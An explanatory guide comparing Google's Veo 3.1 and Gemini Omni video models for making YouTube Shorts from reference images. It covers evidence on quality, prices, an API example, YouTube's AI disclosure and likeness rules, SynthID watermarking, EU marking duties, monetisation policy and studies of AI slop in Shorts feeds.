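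The test almost certainly used the October version. Google dates the test October 2025, and the clips were landscape, the only format the feature offered at the time. Google has since added the January wording about 1080p and 4K to the page but kept the old test. So these results don't support Wong's claim that consistency improved in January, and they don't cover vertical clips from reference images.

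A competitor reported the opposite result before the January update. Barchart's *Kling AI Launches O1, the Industry's First Unified Multimodal Video Model*, a press release from the maker of Kling, reports a "performance win ratio of 247%" for the new model over Ingredients to Video in Veo 3.1 Fast. The judges were professionals who didn't know which model had made which clip. If the ratio means wins divided by losses, Kling won about 71% of the comparisons that had a winner. The two companies' results don't strictly contradict each other, since Kling's maker tested against the cheaper version of Veo. But each company ran its own test and came out ahead, so neither result is a good reason to choose a model.

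Google has also compared Veo 3.1 Lite with Fast. According to Google DeepMind's April 2026 model card, Lite won 54.6% of comparisons on 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% on 646 prompts with an input image. That makes them roughly equal, at least for clips made without ingredients.

### Independent evidence

The academic benchmarks for video from reference images mostly leave Veo out. Yuan and colleagues published one of the main ones, OpenS2V-Eval, in May 2025, five months before Veo 3.1 came out. They tested 18 models on its 180 prompts, each with up to three reference images, using one clip per prompt. They had 173 people vote on 60 of the clips to check the automatic scores against human judgement.

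Later researchers could have included Veo 3.1 but chose other models. *OmniVBench* (2026), a September benchmark, covers Gemini Omni and several Chinese models. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), a report on ByteDance's own model, compares it with two versions of Kling and one of Vidu on this task. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested Veo.

These studies are still a good guide to where faults are likely. Yuan and colleagues found that likeness fell as a clip went on and as the number of reference images rose. The first frames were sometimes blurred or copied from the reference, and in one example no model showed the person's profile accurately. They tested models from early 2025, and current ones are better, but Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with extra references in November 2026. The two Phantom models improved steadily from no references to three, while VACE-14B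 gained nothing after the first and Kaleido got worse with the third. When a Veo clip goes wrong, it is therefore worth trying the prompt with one fewer picture, as well as with a better one.

Public leaderboards rank video models by votes on pairs of clips. They can give a general impression, but a high rank for generating video from text is weak evidence of how well a model follows three reference images. The date of the votes also matters, because Google changed Veo 3.1 without changing its name.

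Hands-on reviews do include Veo 3.1. The most informative is by the blogger dantaylorwatt, in *AI video supertest*, who gave 15 models five challenges about nine months after a similar test in May 2025, so probably just after the January update. Veo 3.1 won two of the five and was the overall winner:

- **Lettering.** The prompt asked for a delivery scooter in Bath with "BODY PARTS TO YOU" on its box, while the camera circled it. Veo kept the words correct and readable, and most of the other models did not.
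- **Character across two scenes.** An elderly woman with an initialled ring had to appear in a room full of toy ducks and then in an operating theatre. Veo had the best character consistency of the 15 models, but gave her two rings instead of one and left out a zoom.
- **Speech.** Three men, all based on one uploaded picture, had to discuss the weather. They took turns correctly, but some of the lip movement was in the wrong place.

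The test was one person's judgement of a few clips, and none of the challenges combined separate pictures of a character, an object and a setting. It is therefore better evidence about Veo 3.1 in general than about Ingredients to Video.

Two smaller reviews are less positive. Curious Refuge's undated *Veo 3.1 (Quality)* gives the model 7.2 out of 10. Its lowest mark is 6.8 for stability from frame to frame, where it found small flickers and stretching in fast movement and crowds. It mentions Ingredients to Video but doesn't score it. Toback (2026), in the Duke University blog post *Veo 3.1 Update*, tried one text prompt about a young Civil War soldier in both Veo 3.0 and 3.1. The 3.1 clip had a sharper picture and crisper sound, but Toback preferred the 3.0 clip because it looked more cinematic. The post is from 25 February, after the January update, but comparing 3.0 with 3.1 doesn't isolate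 that update's effect.

No known controlled test compares Ingredients to Video before and after the January update. Developers who kept clips from late 2025 could run a partial test by sending the same pictures and prompts again, in landscape at 720p, and showing the old and new clips to people who don't know which are which. They would have to include the old failures too, because people tend to keep their best clips, and comparing those with a random new batch would make the update look worse than it is.

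### A checklist for accepting a clip

It helps to watch a clip more than once. You see it as viewers will on a phone at normal speed with sound, but hands and buttons are easier to check at half speed without sound. You can then pause near the start, middle and end to compare each frame with the reference image, and also wherever the character turns her head, since profiles are a common weak point. For a story, it also helps to compare the new clip with the ones you have already accepted.

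*Gloria* (2026), a paper on keeping characters consistent, includes useful checks for details that are easy to overlook. Its judges look for colour shifts over the whole video and check speech for timing, mouth shape and how far the mouth moves. A mouth can open at the right moment but make the wrong shape for the word.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that natural, consistent speech is still a weakness of Veo, particularly in shorter segments. Very short lines, such as "Just the one, please" in the market scene, therefore need extra attention. If that line sounds wrong, a slightly longer sentence may work better.

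Editing can fix some faults without a new clip. If the face is good for six seconds and changes in the last two, the easiest fix is to cut the last two. If the fault is in the middle, the creator can cover it with a close-up of something else, such as the lemon, while the sound continues. A fault may also be bad luck, so the same request can succeed the second time. But if the same fault comes back two or three times, it is time to change the picture or the prompt.

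| Check | Reject or repair the clip if | Likeliest fix |
|---|---|---|
| Face | It is the wrong person from the start | Use a sharper front view and describe the features it shows |
| Face | It changes when the head turns | Add a side view, or keep the character facing the camera |
| Face | The expression from the photo never changes | Use a more neutral photo and state the new expression in the prompt |
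| Hands | Fingers merge, multiply or pass through an object | Try again with one simple action, or frame the shot above the hands |
| Clothing | Buttons, colours or patterns change | Repeat the same description in every prompt and use a full-length picture |
| Product shape | A handle, spout or lid moves or disappears | Use a picture of the side that the clip shows, and keep the camera still |
| Lettering | A word is misspelled or changes during the shot | Move the camera closer, or add the words in an editor afterwards |
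| Background | Doors or furniture move, or the colours shift | Use a picture of the empty setting and a simpler camera move |
| Lip movement | The wrong person speaks, or the mouth and words don't match | Show one speaker at a time, or record the line separately and show something else |
| Speech | Words are garbled, missing or too fast | Shorten a crowded line, or lengthen one of only two or three words |
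| Edges of the vertical frame | The head or an important object is cut off, or YouTube's buttons would cover it | Ask for a wider shot with the face in the upper half, and check it against a safe-zone template |

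## Choosing between Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni

Google recommends Gemini Omni for most new work with its video models, so developers now need a specific reason to choose Veo 3.1. With Omni, a developer can ask for a small fix to a clip, such as adding a missing coat button, instead of generating the whole clip again as Veo 3.1 requires.

Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said Omni combines images, audio, video and text as input, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. But Google's guide to version 1.1, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, says the API doesn't accept audio uploads and ignores the sound in reference videos. A developer can therefore supply a picture of a character's face but not a recording of her voice. Besides pictures, Omni accepts up to three reference videos of three seconds each.

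### How a request to Omni works

This program sends Omni the market scene from the story about the woman in the green coat, then asks for a correction:

```python
import base64
from google import genai

def picture(name):
    with open(name, "rb") as f:
        data = base64.b64encode(f.read()).decode()
    return {"type": "image", "data": data, "mime_type": "image/png"}

prompt = open("market.txt", encoding="utf-8").read()
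client = genai.Client()

first = client.interactions.create(
    model="gemini-omni-1.2-flash",
    input=[picture("front.png"), picture("face.png"),
           picture("market.png"), {"type": "text", "text": prompt}],
    response_format={"type": "video", "aspect_ratio": "9:16"},
)

second = client.interactions.create(
    model="gemini-omni-1.2-flash",
    previous_interaction_id=first.id,
    input="Make the coat buttons brass. Keep everything else the same.",
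)

with open("market.mp4", "wb") as f:
    f.write(base64.b64decode(second.output_video.data))
```

The second request contains no pictures or video because Google's server uses the first request's ID to find the clip to change. Omni returns a complete new video after each edit. Google recommends short instructions, since long descriptions can cause unrequested changes, and suggests including the closing sentence about keeping everything else the same. Omni can't edit voices, so correcting one still requires a new clip or a separate recording.

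Some of Omni's default behavior will surprise Veo users. Omni infers each picture's purpose from the prompt, so it could open the clip on the market photograph instead of using it as a reference. To prevent this, Google recommends stating in the prompt that the images are references and not literal first frames. Omni also tends to cut between several shots unless the prompt asks for a single continuous one.

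Those cuts can be useful. In one example from Google's guide, six reference images show three people and the objects they hold, and the prompt gives each person a few seconds of a ten-second clip. The first two scenes of the green-coat story could share a clip in the same way, using three views of the woman and one picture each of the tram stop and the market. That might keep her appearance more consistent than generating the scenes separately, but this is untested.

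### From preview to version 1.2

Google released Omni Flash to developers as a preview on 30 June 2026. It made clips of three to ten seconds at 720p. Version 1.1 followed on 27 August, when Nangia and Fortin (2026) announced more creative controls in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. Version 1.1 was the first that Google called generally available, meaning ready for normal use. It could extend a clip, move between a first and a last frame, and produce output from 360p to 4K.

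Version 1.2 came out on 5 November. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced 15-second generation and editing, stronger consistency and a 30% lower price. Google planned to send all requests for version 1.1 to version 1.2 from 3 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's release notes.

### Features and price

The table compares the two models in the Gemini API. Omni's limits on length, references and extension come from the release notes for version 1.2.

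| | Veo 3.1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Clip from reference images | 8 seconds | 3 to 15 seconds |
| Reference images | Up to three | Up to six |
| Native vertical video | Yes | Yes |
| Resolution | 720p, 1080p or 4K | 360p, 720p, 1080p or 4K |
| Longest video after extension | 148 seconds | 30 seconds |
| First and last frames | Yes | Yes, for clips of 3 to 10 seconds |
| First frame plus a separate reference image | No | Yes |
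| Editing by conversation | No | Yes |
| Sound | Yes | Yes |
| Price per second at 720p | $0.40 | About $0.07 |
| Price per second at 1080p | $0.40 | About $0.10 |
| Price per second at 4K | $0.60 | About $0.21 |

Resolution is no reason to prefer either model for a Short. Google says Omni produces 1080p and 4K video by upscaling, and Veo probably does too.

Google's release notes price Omni's video at $12 per million tokens, the units in which Google measures the model's output. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), an entry in a software directory that draws on Google's pricing page, adds that Google counts 5,792 tokens for each second at 720p. The price in dollars per second is therefore

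$$5{,}792 \times \frac{12}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.07$$

The earlier price supports this. Build Fast with AI (2026) put the June preview at $0.10 per second, and a 30% cut brings that to $0.07. The table's 1080p and 4K prices come from TrustList.

An eight-second clip at 720p costs about $0.56 with Omni, $0.80 with Veo 3.1 Fast and $3.20 with the full Veo model. The gap is wider for shorter shots because Veo's clip length is fixed at eight seconds. A three-second close-up of the lemon would cost about $0.21 with Omni and still $3.20 with the full Veo model. Edits reduce the saving, since Omni generates a whole new video for each one and Google presumably charges for it. Veo 3.1 Lite is cheaper than Omni, but it probably doesn't take reference images.

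### Are there still reasons to choose Veo?

As of September 2026, Google recommended Veo for scene extension, last-frame control and older software. Omni had gained the first two in August, so part of this advice was already out of date.

**Last frames** are no longer a good reason to choose Veo, because Omni accepts both a first and a last frame. Using the same picture for both makes the clip loop. Omni can also combine a first frame with a separate reference image. This would help with the stairwell scene, where the woman starts with her back to the camera, because the first frame could set the composition while another picture supplied her face.

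**Extension.** Veo still has one clear advantage, because it can extend a video to 148 seconds and Omni only to 30. Omni 1.1 allowed 40 seconds, so a program that relied on more than 30 may now fail. But a creator can join separate Omni clips at a cut, so Veo's longer limit matters mainly for an unbroken scene of more than 30 seconds.

Omni may well be better for shorter extensions, because it uses the last ten seconds of the existing video as context, whereas Veo uses only the last second. If the woman turns away from the camera three seconds before the end, Omni still has footage of her face to work from. A developer can also attach the reference images again. Omni may change some of the old clip's final frames to smooth the join, so those are worth checking too.

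Changing the model name isn't enough to make a program written for Veo work with Omni. Omni uses a different part of Google's API, with a different format for images and settings, and has no separate field for negative prompts. Rewriting a small script takes an afternoon at most, but a company with its own queue, billing and safety checks has more to change and test.

Another consideration is each model's release status, which differs between Google Cloud and the Gemini API. Veo 3.1 is generally available on Google Cloud, while Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* describes Omni 1.1 as a preview. In the Gemini API, Omni is generally available and Veo is still in preview. Oberoi reported in November that businesses could also use Omni 1.2 through Google Cloud.

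### Which model makes better clips?

Google credits Omni with "superior video coherence" and character consistency in its guide but gives no measurements. The improvements it announced for version 1.2 are over earlier Omni models, so they don't show how Omni compares with Veo. Google is also inconsistent about which model is best. Google DeepMind was still calling Veo 3.1 "our leading video generation model" in November.

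There is little independent evidence. TrustList found no independent test of Omni 1.2 when it listed the model. PriceMyAI's *Google Veo (Flow) Pricing* (2026) reported in June that Veo 3.1 ranked fourth for image-to-video with audio on Artificial Analysis, a site where people vote on pairs of clips. Developers could not yet use Omni then, and rankings in this field may change considerably in six months.

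Omni's larger limits don't guarantee better results either. With other models, Zhang et al. and Yuan et al. found that longer clips drift more and extra references can reduce likeness. It is therefore sensible to start with eight seconds and three pictures in Omni, and to add more only if the scene needs it.

The most useful comparison uses the creator's own character. Both models can receive the same three pictures and the same prompt, in 9:16 at 720p, but the prompt needs to ask Omni for one continuous shot, or viewers may be judging the cuts. Twenty pairs of eight-second clips would cost about $75 with the full Veo model, or $27 with Fast.

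### How long will Veo 3.1 remain available?

Google scheduled Veo 2 and Veo 3 to shut down in the Gemini API on 30 June 2026, the day the Omni preview appeared. It announced the shutdown in the change log on 15 June and told developers to move to Veo 3.1. Google Cloud set the same date for its own versions and named the same replacement.

Neither Google's change log up to 13 October nor Releasebot's copy of the entries from 27 October to 3 December lists a shutdown date for Veo 3.1 in the Gemini API. Google publishes such dates on a separate deprecations page, which developers should check before starting a long project and regularly afterwards.

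Veo 3.1's availability is more certain on Google Cloud, where Google has promised to keep the full model and Fast until at least 4 May 2027. Google is also still adding features there. The 11 November entry in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) introduces a label for Veo requests that lets a company attribute a rule violation to one of its users instead of risking action against its whole project. In Flow, however, Google scheduled the larger Veo 3.1 models for removal on 5 December.

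How Google retires a model matters as much as when. Programs written for Omni 1.1 still work because Google redirects their requests to version 1.2. Google is less likely to redirect Veo requests to Omni, because the two use different request formats. Without a redirect, a program written for Veo would stop working when the model is retired.

### What to do in three common cases

For **a new project**, I would start with Omni 1.2. It costs less than any Veo model that clearly accepts three reference images, and it lets the developer correct a clip that is almost right. I would start with Veo only for an unbroken scene longer than 30 seconds, or if it clearly did better in a test using the project's own pictures.

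**An existing Veo program** can stay as it is for now if it runs on Google Cloud and its clips are good enough. If it uses the Gemini API, it makes sense to write and test an Omni version soon, given how little notice Veo 3 users had. Whether to switch at once depends on how much it would save. A hundred eight-second clips at 1080p cost $320 with the full Veo model and about $83 with Omni, a saving that could soon cover the cost of switching. The same clips cost $96 with Fast, so switching from that model saves only about $13.

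**A series whose character was made in Veo** needs more care, because viewers already know her face. The creator can remake one published scene in Omni from the original reference images and show both versions to a few regular viewers. If they accept her as the same woman, the next episode is a good time to switch. If they don't, the creator can finish the current story in Veo through the API and could still use Omni for shots without her. Both models produce 24 frames per second, so their clips can share a timeline without frame-rate conversion.

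If the original pictures are lost, short excerpts from the old clips can serve as video references. Omni can also edit an uploaded Veo clip directly, but not for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Her voice is harder to carry over because Omni doesn't accept a recording of it. If the series depends on her voice, its creator may have to stay with Veo or record her lines separately.

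## Publishing on YouTube: labels, watermarks and rules on AI video

YouTube requires a label on realistic AI clips, whichever model made them. It can add the label to clips from its own tools, but creators who make such clips in the Gemini app, Flow or the Gemini API have to declare them as AI-made when uploading.

### What creators must disclose

YouTube's current rule, in *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, covers photorealistic video that a creator has generated or "meaningfully" altered with AI. Creators must disclose AI use if the video makes a real person appear to do or say something they didn't, alters footage of a real place or event, or shows a realistic scene that never took place. They must also disclose AI-generated music when it is the main focus of a video. Colour correction, background blur, upscaling and help with a script are exempt.

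The creator answers an "AI use" question in the Attributes section of YouTube Studio, the site's tool for managing uploads. If the answer is yes, YouTube adds a label. On a Short, the label for realistic content now appears over the picture, a change that came with YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* in May 2026. Before that, most labels were in the expanded description, which viewers had to open. Labels for cartoons and other unrealistic AI content still appear there.

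Without asking the creator, YouTube may also label clips from its own AI tools, files with C2PA metadata (a signed record of where a file came from), and videos that its systems identify as AI-generated. A creator can remove a mistaken label by answering "No" in Studio, unless the clip came from YouTube's tools, the label is based on C2PA metadata, or a reviewer added it by hand. The help page's rule on C2PA is probably too broad, since some cameras attach the same kind of record to ordinary photographs. Under the May announcement, the label is permanent only if the record marks the content as fully AI-generated.

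Relying on YouTube to label AI videos is unwise. In April, an older version of its help page, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, said that Shorts made with YouTube's AI tools needed no further disclosure. The current page says only that YouTube "may" label them. *YouTube to display AI labels more prominently on photorealistic AI-generated content*, a summary from the news aggregator Feedbagel, quotes an April test in which YouTube failed to label half of the videos from Google's own generator. The test predates automatic detection, so the failure rate may be lower now. Someone who exports a project from YouTube Create and uploads the file still has good reason to answer "Yes" to the disclosure question.

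If creators consistently fail to disclose AI use, YouTube can manually label or remove their videos, or suspend them from the YouTube Partner Program, which gives them a share of advertising and subscription revenue. The word "consistently" suggests that creators won't lose this income for forgetting to disclose once.

YouTube says an AI disclosure label doesn't by itself affect a video's recommendations or whether it can earn money. The label could still reduce recommendations indirectly if viewers swipe past labelled Shorts, because recommendations depend partly on what people watch.

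### A cartoon, a street scene and a real person

A creator doesn't have to disclose the use of AI in a cartoon about a fox who delivers letters on Mars, because nobody could mistake it for a real event. YouTube gives similar examples, including a unicorn ride through a fantasy world. If YouTube's own tool made the cartoon, a label may still appear in the description. The creator does need to check the style setting, because the default in YouTube Create's text tool is "Photorealistic". If the fox sings an AI-generated song that is the whole point of the Short, the creator has to disclose the music.

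The market scene with the woman in the green coat needs disclosure because it is realistic and didn't happen, even though she doesn't exist and a video of her buying a lemon is unlikely to harm anyone. The rule also covers videos that are only partly AI-generated, so the hiker who put eight generated seconds between two pieces of real footage has to disclose them, even though the woman in the clip is meant to be her. But she could clone her own voice for a voiceover without disclosing it.

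Suppose a café owner uploads a photo of the town's mayor as a reference image and has her call his coffee the best in town. He has to disclose that the clip is AI-generated even if she agreed to it. If she didn't agree, the label doesn't give him permission to use her face, and she can ask YouTube to take the video down. According to Search Engine Journal, AI disclosure is only one of the factors YouTube considers when it judges such a request.

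### How an invisible watermark works

When someone downloads a Short and posts it elsewhere, YouTube's label is lost, but the SynthID watermark can remain because it is part of the picture. YouTube also adds the watermark to clips made with its own AI tools.

A simplified watermark shows how software can find something that viewers can't see. Let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$, relative to the average for the frame. The software has a secret pattern $w_i$, which assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel at random. It adds a faint copy of the pattern, with strength $a$:

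$$y_i = x_i + a\,w_i$$

To look for the mark, a detector multiplies each pixel by its place in the pattern and takes the average over all $n$ pixels. Since $w_i^2 = 1$, the result is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i w_i = a + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i w_i$$

The last term is close to zero because the picture is unrelated to the secret pattern. If brightness has a standard deviation of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, this term has a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.05 for the 921,600 pixels of a 720p frame. Changing each pixel by one brightness level gives $s \approx 1$, about 19 standard deviations above the value expected from an unmarked frame.

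Cropping or blurring the video can defeat this simple version. If someone crops the frame and the pattern no longer lines up with the pixels, the average falls to about zero. If blurring leaves only a tenth of the pattern, $s$ is about two standard deviations above zero, which could easily happen by chance.

SynthID uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern to watermark content. For images, Google DeepMind has described training two networks together, one to add the watermark and one to detect it. Developers can make this kind of watermark more robust by cropping, compressing or recolouring images during training, so that the networks learn a mark that survives those changes. For video, Google watermarks every frame.

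A watermark detector needs a threshold low enough to catch damaged marks but high enough to avoid flagging real videos. Research on invisible watermarks generally finds that good ones survive everyday changes such as moderate compression and resizing. They are much weaker against deliberate removal, for example by adding noise to a picture and having an image model rebuild it. Google has said that SynthID isn't foolproof against extreme editing.

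### What a check in the Gemini app can show

At its launch, the Gemini app's check for Google-made video accepted files of up to 90 seconds and 100 MB. It checked the sound and the picture separately for SynthID and could identify which part of the video contained the mark. For the hiker's Short, it would ideally flag the eight seconds in the hut but not the real footage of the climb.

A positive result is good evidence that Google's AI generated or edited at least part of a video. It doesn't show that the whole video is artificial, or that its maker meant to deceive anyone.

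A negative result is much weaker evidence. The video may come from a model that doesn't use SynthID, or editing may have destroyed the watermark. Suppose 20 of 100 suspicious videos are AI-generated, ten of them come from Google's models, and the detector catches nine of those ten. If it raises no false alarms, 91 videos get a negative result, and 11 of them are still AI-generated:

$$\frac{20-9}{100-9} \approx 12\%$$

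In this example, a negative result only lowers the chance that a video is AI-generated from 20% to 12%. Even a video made without AI can mislead people if its scene is staged or its caption is false.

The Gemini app's response may also include an assessment of whether a video looks artificial. This assessment comes from a general-purpose model, so it is weaker evidence than a detected watermark.

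### Using a photograph of someone else

A friend who agrees to pose for a photograph hasn't necessarily agreed to appear in an AI video, speaking words that someone else wrote. It is best to get written permission covering the person's face, voice and lines, and where the clip will appear. This can also help keep the video online, because documented consent is one of YouTube's grounds for disputing a complaint.

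YouTube's likeness detection tool helps people find AI videos of themselves. It was once limited to certain creators, but Social Media Today reported that YouTube opened it to all users over 18 in May 2026. To enrol, a person gives YouTube a government ID and a short video of their face. Verification can take up to five days. The system then scans each newly uploaded video once and shows the person any likely matches.

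As of April, the tool recognised only faces and was unavailable in some countries. YouTube planned to add voices during 2026. The tool scans only new uploads, so it probably won't find a Short that was already online when the person enrolled. But people can report a video, including one that imitates their voice, through YouTube's privacy complaint process without using the tool.

YouTube doesn't grant every removal request. *AI*, its overview of AI policies, lists parody, satire and whether the person is uniquely identifiable among the factors YouTube considers. The bar may be higher for public officials and celebrities, so the mayor in the café clip might have more trouble with a removal request than a private citizen would. However, a fake endorsement in an advertisement is hard to defend as parody.

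A successful complaint can block the video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reported that such a block doesn't put a strike on the channel. There is no option to leave the video up and share the revenue, as there sometimes is with Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copies of registered music and video. The uploader can see who filed the complaint and whose likeness it concerns.

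In August, YouTube announced four grounds for disputing a complaint:

- The person gave documented permission.
- The video is parody, satire or in the public interest.
- The video is real footage that nobody altered with AI.
- The person doesn't appear in the video.

The third ground doesn't help with a Veo clip. The fourth could matter even to someone who never uses photographs of real people, because an invented face may resemble a real one by chance. If a stranger claimed to be the woman in the green coat, her creator could dispute it. The original Nano Banana pictures and their prompts are worth keeping as evidence.

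### Copyright in photographs, characters and products

A creator who uploads a professional portrait as a reference image may need permission from the copyright holder as well as the person pictured, because copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer or their employer.

Copyright can also protect the distinctive appearance of film and cartoon characters, so a new drawing of a famous character made with an image model isn't a safe substitute for a still from the film. Huxiu's *YouTube的AI生死局* (2026), a Chinese edition of a Forbes article, quotes a former YouTube executive who asked what would happen if someone made Mickey Mouse sing a Kendrick Lamar song and Disney objected. That video could involve separate rights in the character, the song and the rapper's voice.

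Products are often easier, since a creator can usually show an ordinary kettle without asking its maker. But artwork on the packaging may be copyrighted, and the logo may be a trademark. The risk grows if the clip implies that the company sponsored it or shows the product doing something it can't. A shop that sells the kettle would also be wise to check that Veo hasn't changed its handle or size, since a mistake could mislead customers.

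The details depend on the country and the use, and exceptions such as fair use in the United States may apply. An original character avoids most of these problems and can appear in any number of Shorts.

### EU rules on marking AI video

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate marking rules. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) lists them among the rules that began to apply in 2026, and *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that labels were compulsory for some advertisements in the EU. The July amendment delayed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but did not remove these transparency duties.

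Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a way that software can detect. Google must do this for Veo clips, and SynthID is an obvious way to do it. The amendment gave generators already on the market, such as Veo 3.1, extra time, apparently until 2 December 2026. If that date is right, the duty now covers them too.

Creators' duty under the Act is to disclose deepfakes, which it defines as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The duty covers businesses and others who use AI professionally, but not purely personal use, so a creator who earns money from Shorts should assume that it applies. Creators outside the EU should assume the same if their clips are meant for viewers there, because the Act can cover AI output used in the EU.

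The EU and YouTube don't always require disclosure for the same videos. Both require it for the fake mayor, which is clearly a deepfake. An invented woman in an invented market may fall outside the EU's definition, since neither exists, but YouTube still requires a label. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, the Act still requires disclosure, but the creator can make it in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

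YouTube's label over a Short is probably clear enough for the EU in most cases, but a business might also put "Made with AI" in the video itself so that the words remain if someone reposts the Short on another site.

### When AI-made Shorts can earn money

YouTube lets AI-made Shorts earn money if the channel is in the Partner Program and the videos are original enough. On 16 July 2026, it clarified its rules on what it had called "inauthentic content", according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the policy wasn't new and that the new guidance was meant to give creators more useful feedback (*YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”*, 2026).

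YouTube names three kinds of content that can't earn money. The first is generic or repetitive content, which looks as if it came from a template. The second is "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, such as repeated scenes of animals in danger or shocking clips with no real story. The third is AI personas that pose as human experts and give advice on sensitive topics such as health, law, finance or politics.

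Reference images make it easy to produce both good and bad series. YouTube explicitly allows a series with the same characters, as long as each episode has its own story or idea. It also allows creators to use AI to show a unique character and story they invented. These examples apply the policy to the kinds of Shorts that Veo can make:

| Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
|---|---|
| The woman in the green coat has a different adventure in each Short | She loses her purse and finds it again in every Short |
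| Several AI clips tell one coherent story | Unrelated AI clips follow each other to shock viewers |
| A creator puts a personal joke into a popular trend | A creator fills in a popular template with new names |
| A fictional doctor has a bad day in a comedy | An AI doctor recommends remedies to viewers |

Reviewers judge the channel as a whole but can't watch every video, so they may concentrate on its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those with the most watch time. One weak Short is therefore unlikely to decide the review, but fifty similar ones might. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) explained that channels with too much of this content can be removed from the Partner Program.

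The label and the monetisation policy are separate. A realistic AI film with a good story can carry a label and earn money, but a creator who discloses every clip correctly can still earn nothing because the videos are repetitive. YouTube prohibits opening a second channel to get around a suspension and can close all of a creator's channels for doing so.

YouTube's rule for music is stricter. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, reported in December that YouTube was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from payouts funded by music subscriptions. This shouldn't affect an ordinary Short with a few seconds of Veo's background sound, but it matters to anyone hoping to release the soundtrack as a song. Hutchinson pointed out that it may be hard to decide which tracks count as fully AI-generated.

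### Do these tools fill feeds with poor videos?

Critics object that tools like Ingredients to Video make it too easy to flood YouTube with "AI slop", careless videos made to attract views. The best-known evidence comes from Kapwing, which itself makes AI video tools. For a November 2025 report, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and logged the first 500 Shorts it was shown. According to TechRound, 104 of them (21%) were AI-generated. Kapwing also classed 165 (33%) as "brainrot", its term for compulsive nonsense.

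AI-generated videos aren't necessarily bad, and people can make brainrot without AI, so the 21% isn't a reliable measure of slop. People often repeat it as one, as in The Decoder's headline *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*.

The test also used a single new account, so it says little about what regular viewers see. The mix changed even during the test. None of the first 16 Shorts contained AI slop. If every Short had had the same 20.8% chance of being AI-generated, the chance of a run of 16 without one would have been

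$$(1-0.208)^{16} \approx 2.4\%$$

The feed probably changed as Kapwing's tester kept watching, so a test of 100 or 2,000 Shorts might have produced a different figure.

Forbes has since repeated the test with a long-used account and found that 17.5% of 200 Shorts were AI-generated, according to Huxiu. This partly answers the objection about new accounts. The difference from Kapwing's figure is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that the problem has shrunk or that older accounts see less AI video. Both tests also depend on someone recognising AI video, which gets harder as the models improve.

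A later Kapwing study put the share of AI slop among videos shown to new TikTok accounts at 59%, about three times the YouTube figure, according to *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026).

Creators have a financial incentive to make such videos. According to The Decoder, Kapwing estimated that one Indian channel about an animated monkey in absurd situations earned $4.25 million a year. A creator who can make a clip for free in Shorts needs very few views to make a profit.

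YouTube replied to the criticism by saying that generative AI is a tool people can use to make both good and bad videos. In a statement to Forbes, it also dismissed Kapwing's report as isolated and unverified, and said it shows new users a varied selection of videos to learn what interests them. The first point is fair, and a careful four-shot story about a woman and a lemon is a small example of a good use. But the point doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a tool that makes video almost free can increase the number of bad videos far more than the number of good ones, and YouTube decides which of them to recommend.

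YouTube has taken AI slop more seriously in 2026. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made managing it a priority in his annual letter, Fortune (2026) reported. By June, YouTube had closed 16 channels with a total of 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that people who make their own videos but never show their faces said the crackdown was hurting them too. Any system that looks for signs of mass production will make some mistakes of this kind, so creators have good reason to keep their scripts, pictures and project files.

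Romero (2026) reported in *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content* that YouTube changed its recommendations in October to show fewer unoriginal Shorts. Romero's example was a channel that cuts up other people's long videos, so the change may do little about an AI clip that is original but dull.

Some critics want much stronger limits, especially for children. In April, more than 200 organisations and experts backed a letter from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, Fortune reported. Fairplay wanted YouTube to stop recommending AI content to anyone under 18 and to let parents turn it off. YouTube said it was developing AI labels for YouTube Kids but gave no date.

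Adults can't turn AI videos off either. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, November 2026) suggests setting a time limit for Shorts or paying for YouTube Premium, which removes all advertisements, including AI-generated ones. Neither option filters AI videos by quality.
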